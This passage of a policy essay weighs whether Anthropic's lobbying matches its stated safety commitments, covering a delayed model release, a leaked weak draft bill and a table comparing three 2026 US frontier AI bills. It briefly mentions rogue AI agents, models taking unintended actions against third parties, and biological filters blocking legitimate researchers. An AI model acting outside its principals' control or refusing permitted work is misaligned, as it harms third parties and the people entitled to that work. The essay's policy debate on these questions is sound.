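新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, adds detail on what Anthropic gave up in some of these cases. The company had trained a Mythos-class model by February 2026 but released one to the public only in June, after its defences against misuse for hacking were ready. That four-month delay is a large part of a lead that Amodei measures in months. The biological filters block legitimate researchers, and competitors advertise their own looser limits. In the company's tests, an August update cut biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The gift of shares still needed the shareholders' approval. Amodei gave no dollar figure for any of this.

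Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial and sees no hidden scheme, though he thinks other pressures forced the company's decisions in several cases. The costs are good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but weaker evidence on the charge against it, which concerns the laws it asks for. A company can run itself carefully and still ask for rules too weak to restrain a careless competitor.

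Three of Amodei's nine items are about what governments should do. SB 53 mostly required companies to keep doing what Anthropic did already, and export controls mainly restrain Chinese developers. Of the three, the June essay counts most in his favour, because it asked for government power over Anthropic's own releases. But Calvin's ninth item, the most damaging policy item on his list, is the company's legislative version of the same proposal, which made the blocking power much harder to use.

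Calvin asked readers to imagine that OpenAI had done the same nine things. He thought Anthropic's employees would have called them proof of greed and indifference to human life. The comparison is a fair test of bias, but it doesn't prove the acts were wrong, because people may reasonably judge the same business deal differently when they trust one company more. The test works best on the draft bill, since a court would apply the text the same way whoever wrote it.

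### Bullock's challenge and the three bills

In December, Charlie Bullock of LawAI argued that Anthropic should be "judged on the basis of its actions". He is open to some compromises. In July, he had called the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI yet, but argued that its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful as written.

In the same reply on X in which he admitted not having read the October draft, Amodei promised to support his five principles for legislation. That promise is easy to keep and commits him to much less than supporting a particular bill would. In 2023 he endorsed mandatory testing in principle, and within two years his company was opposing government standards. By the first week of December there were three serious bills he could have supported, which Hashim and colleagues compared.

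All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and his co-authors called a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable. The bills differ in how much they would require of developers.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
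|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | None in advance, but the government can block a dangerous model | Approval before release | Meeting standards that the government sets |
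| Limits on the pace of capability growth | No | No | Yes |

The MONITOR Act would introduce licensing and in effect put into law what the Trump administration was already doing. The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan was still talking to Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led the first version with her, but he had not formally joined the new one.

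The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's principles. Its evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before release. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could require a company to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers would put Amodei's fourth and fifth principles into law. The bill goes further than he has on liability, since it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, so he could object to that part in good faith.

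The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would begin 18 months after passage, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, those delayed measures would start in December 2028, about six months after the end of the period in which Amodei expects powerful AI.

Hashim and his co-authors do not mention Anthropic endorsing any of the three. Two of the texts were only days old in the first week of December, so Anthropic's silence then means little, but silence in the spring would mean much more. The excuse that no strong bill can pass may also be weaker by then, because Democrats take control of Congress in January, though a president who has resisted regulation can still veto a bill.

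### Telling strategy from weak commitment

A company that privately wants strong laws but asks for modest ones will usually look like a company that wants modest laws. The two companies should behave differently in at least three situations.

If Anthropic is acting strategically, it has no reason to ask for less in private lobbying than in public, and may well ask for more. In May 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic was urging members of Congress to vote against the ban on state AI laws, and that this irritated White House officials. Amodei made the same case publicly the following month, so in that instance the private and public positions matched. The October draft is evidence the other way, because it was much weaker than the June essay and became public only through a leak. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger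 SB 53, which would support his case, but nobody has published the letters or drafts that would confirm it.

Only one draft has leaked, so outsiders can't tell how often Anthropic asks lawmakers for less in private than it does in public. Its funding of Public First Action, which backed Wiener's campaign, shows that it will spend money to support friendly legislators, but doesn't show what it asks of them. Anthropic could settle much of this question by publishing every legislative text it gives to lawmakers.

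A strategist should also ask for more as soon as politics allows, and Anthropic's requests have mostly grown since 2025. But a company with weak commitment would also ask for more once strict rules looked likely, to shape them. Whether the company moves before or after the politicians better distinguishes the two. In June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic was well ahead of Washington, which fits a strategist better.

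The October draft fits badly with that reading. Rogue agents had made AI safety a leading issue over the summer, the FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties, and the coalition had told the Senate its minimum demands. Anthropic's text asked for less even though more had become politically possible. Mowshowitz thought that offering such a text as late as September was a very bad sign. Carelessness could also explain the draft, since Amodei had not read it, and so could the company's fear of the administration. Neither is a strategy of moderation, which would not usually involve undercutting a bill with bipartisan sponsors.

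The most informative evidence about Anthropic's motives would be its support for a rule that burdens it more than its rivals. Much of what the company has backed would burden its rivals more. A law requiring published safety plans would require little change from a company that already publishes them, and a law requiring biological filters would fall hardest on competitors that advertise looser limits. These laws may be excellent, but Anthropic would support them even if it were purely selfish.

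Limits on self-improvement are different, because a compulsory wait before a new model can work on its successors is hardest on the company that gets the most research out of its newest model. Claude's 26% share of development tasks suggests that a wait would slow Anthropic, but without comparable figures from OpenAI and Google, nobody can say that it would slow Anthropic the most. Rules that apply only above a certain level of capability also bind the leading company first and give the others time to catch up. Amodei has asked for both kinds of rule in outline, which is the best recent evidence that he means what he says, though supporting them in a bill would be better evidence.

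He can supply it without accepting the SAFE AI Act as written. Anthropic's June framework would have started outside evaluations within six months of a law's passage, and the company could ask the bill's sponsors to replace their 18-month delay with that deadline.
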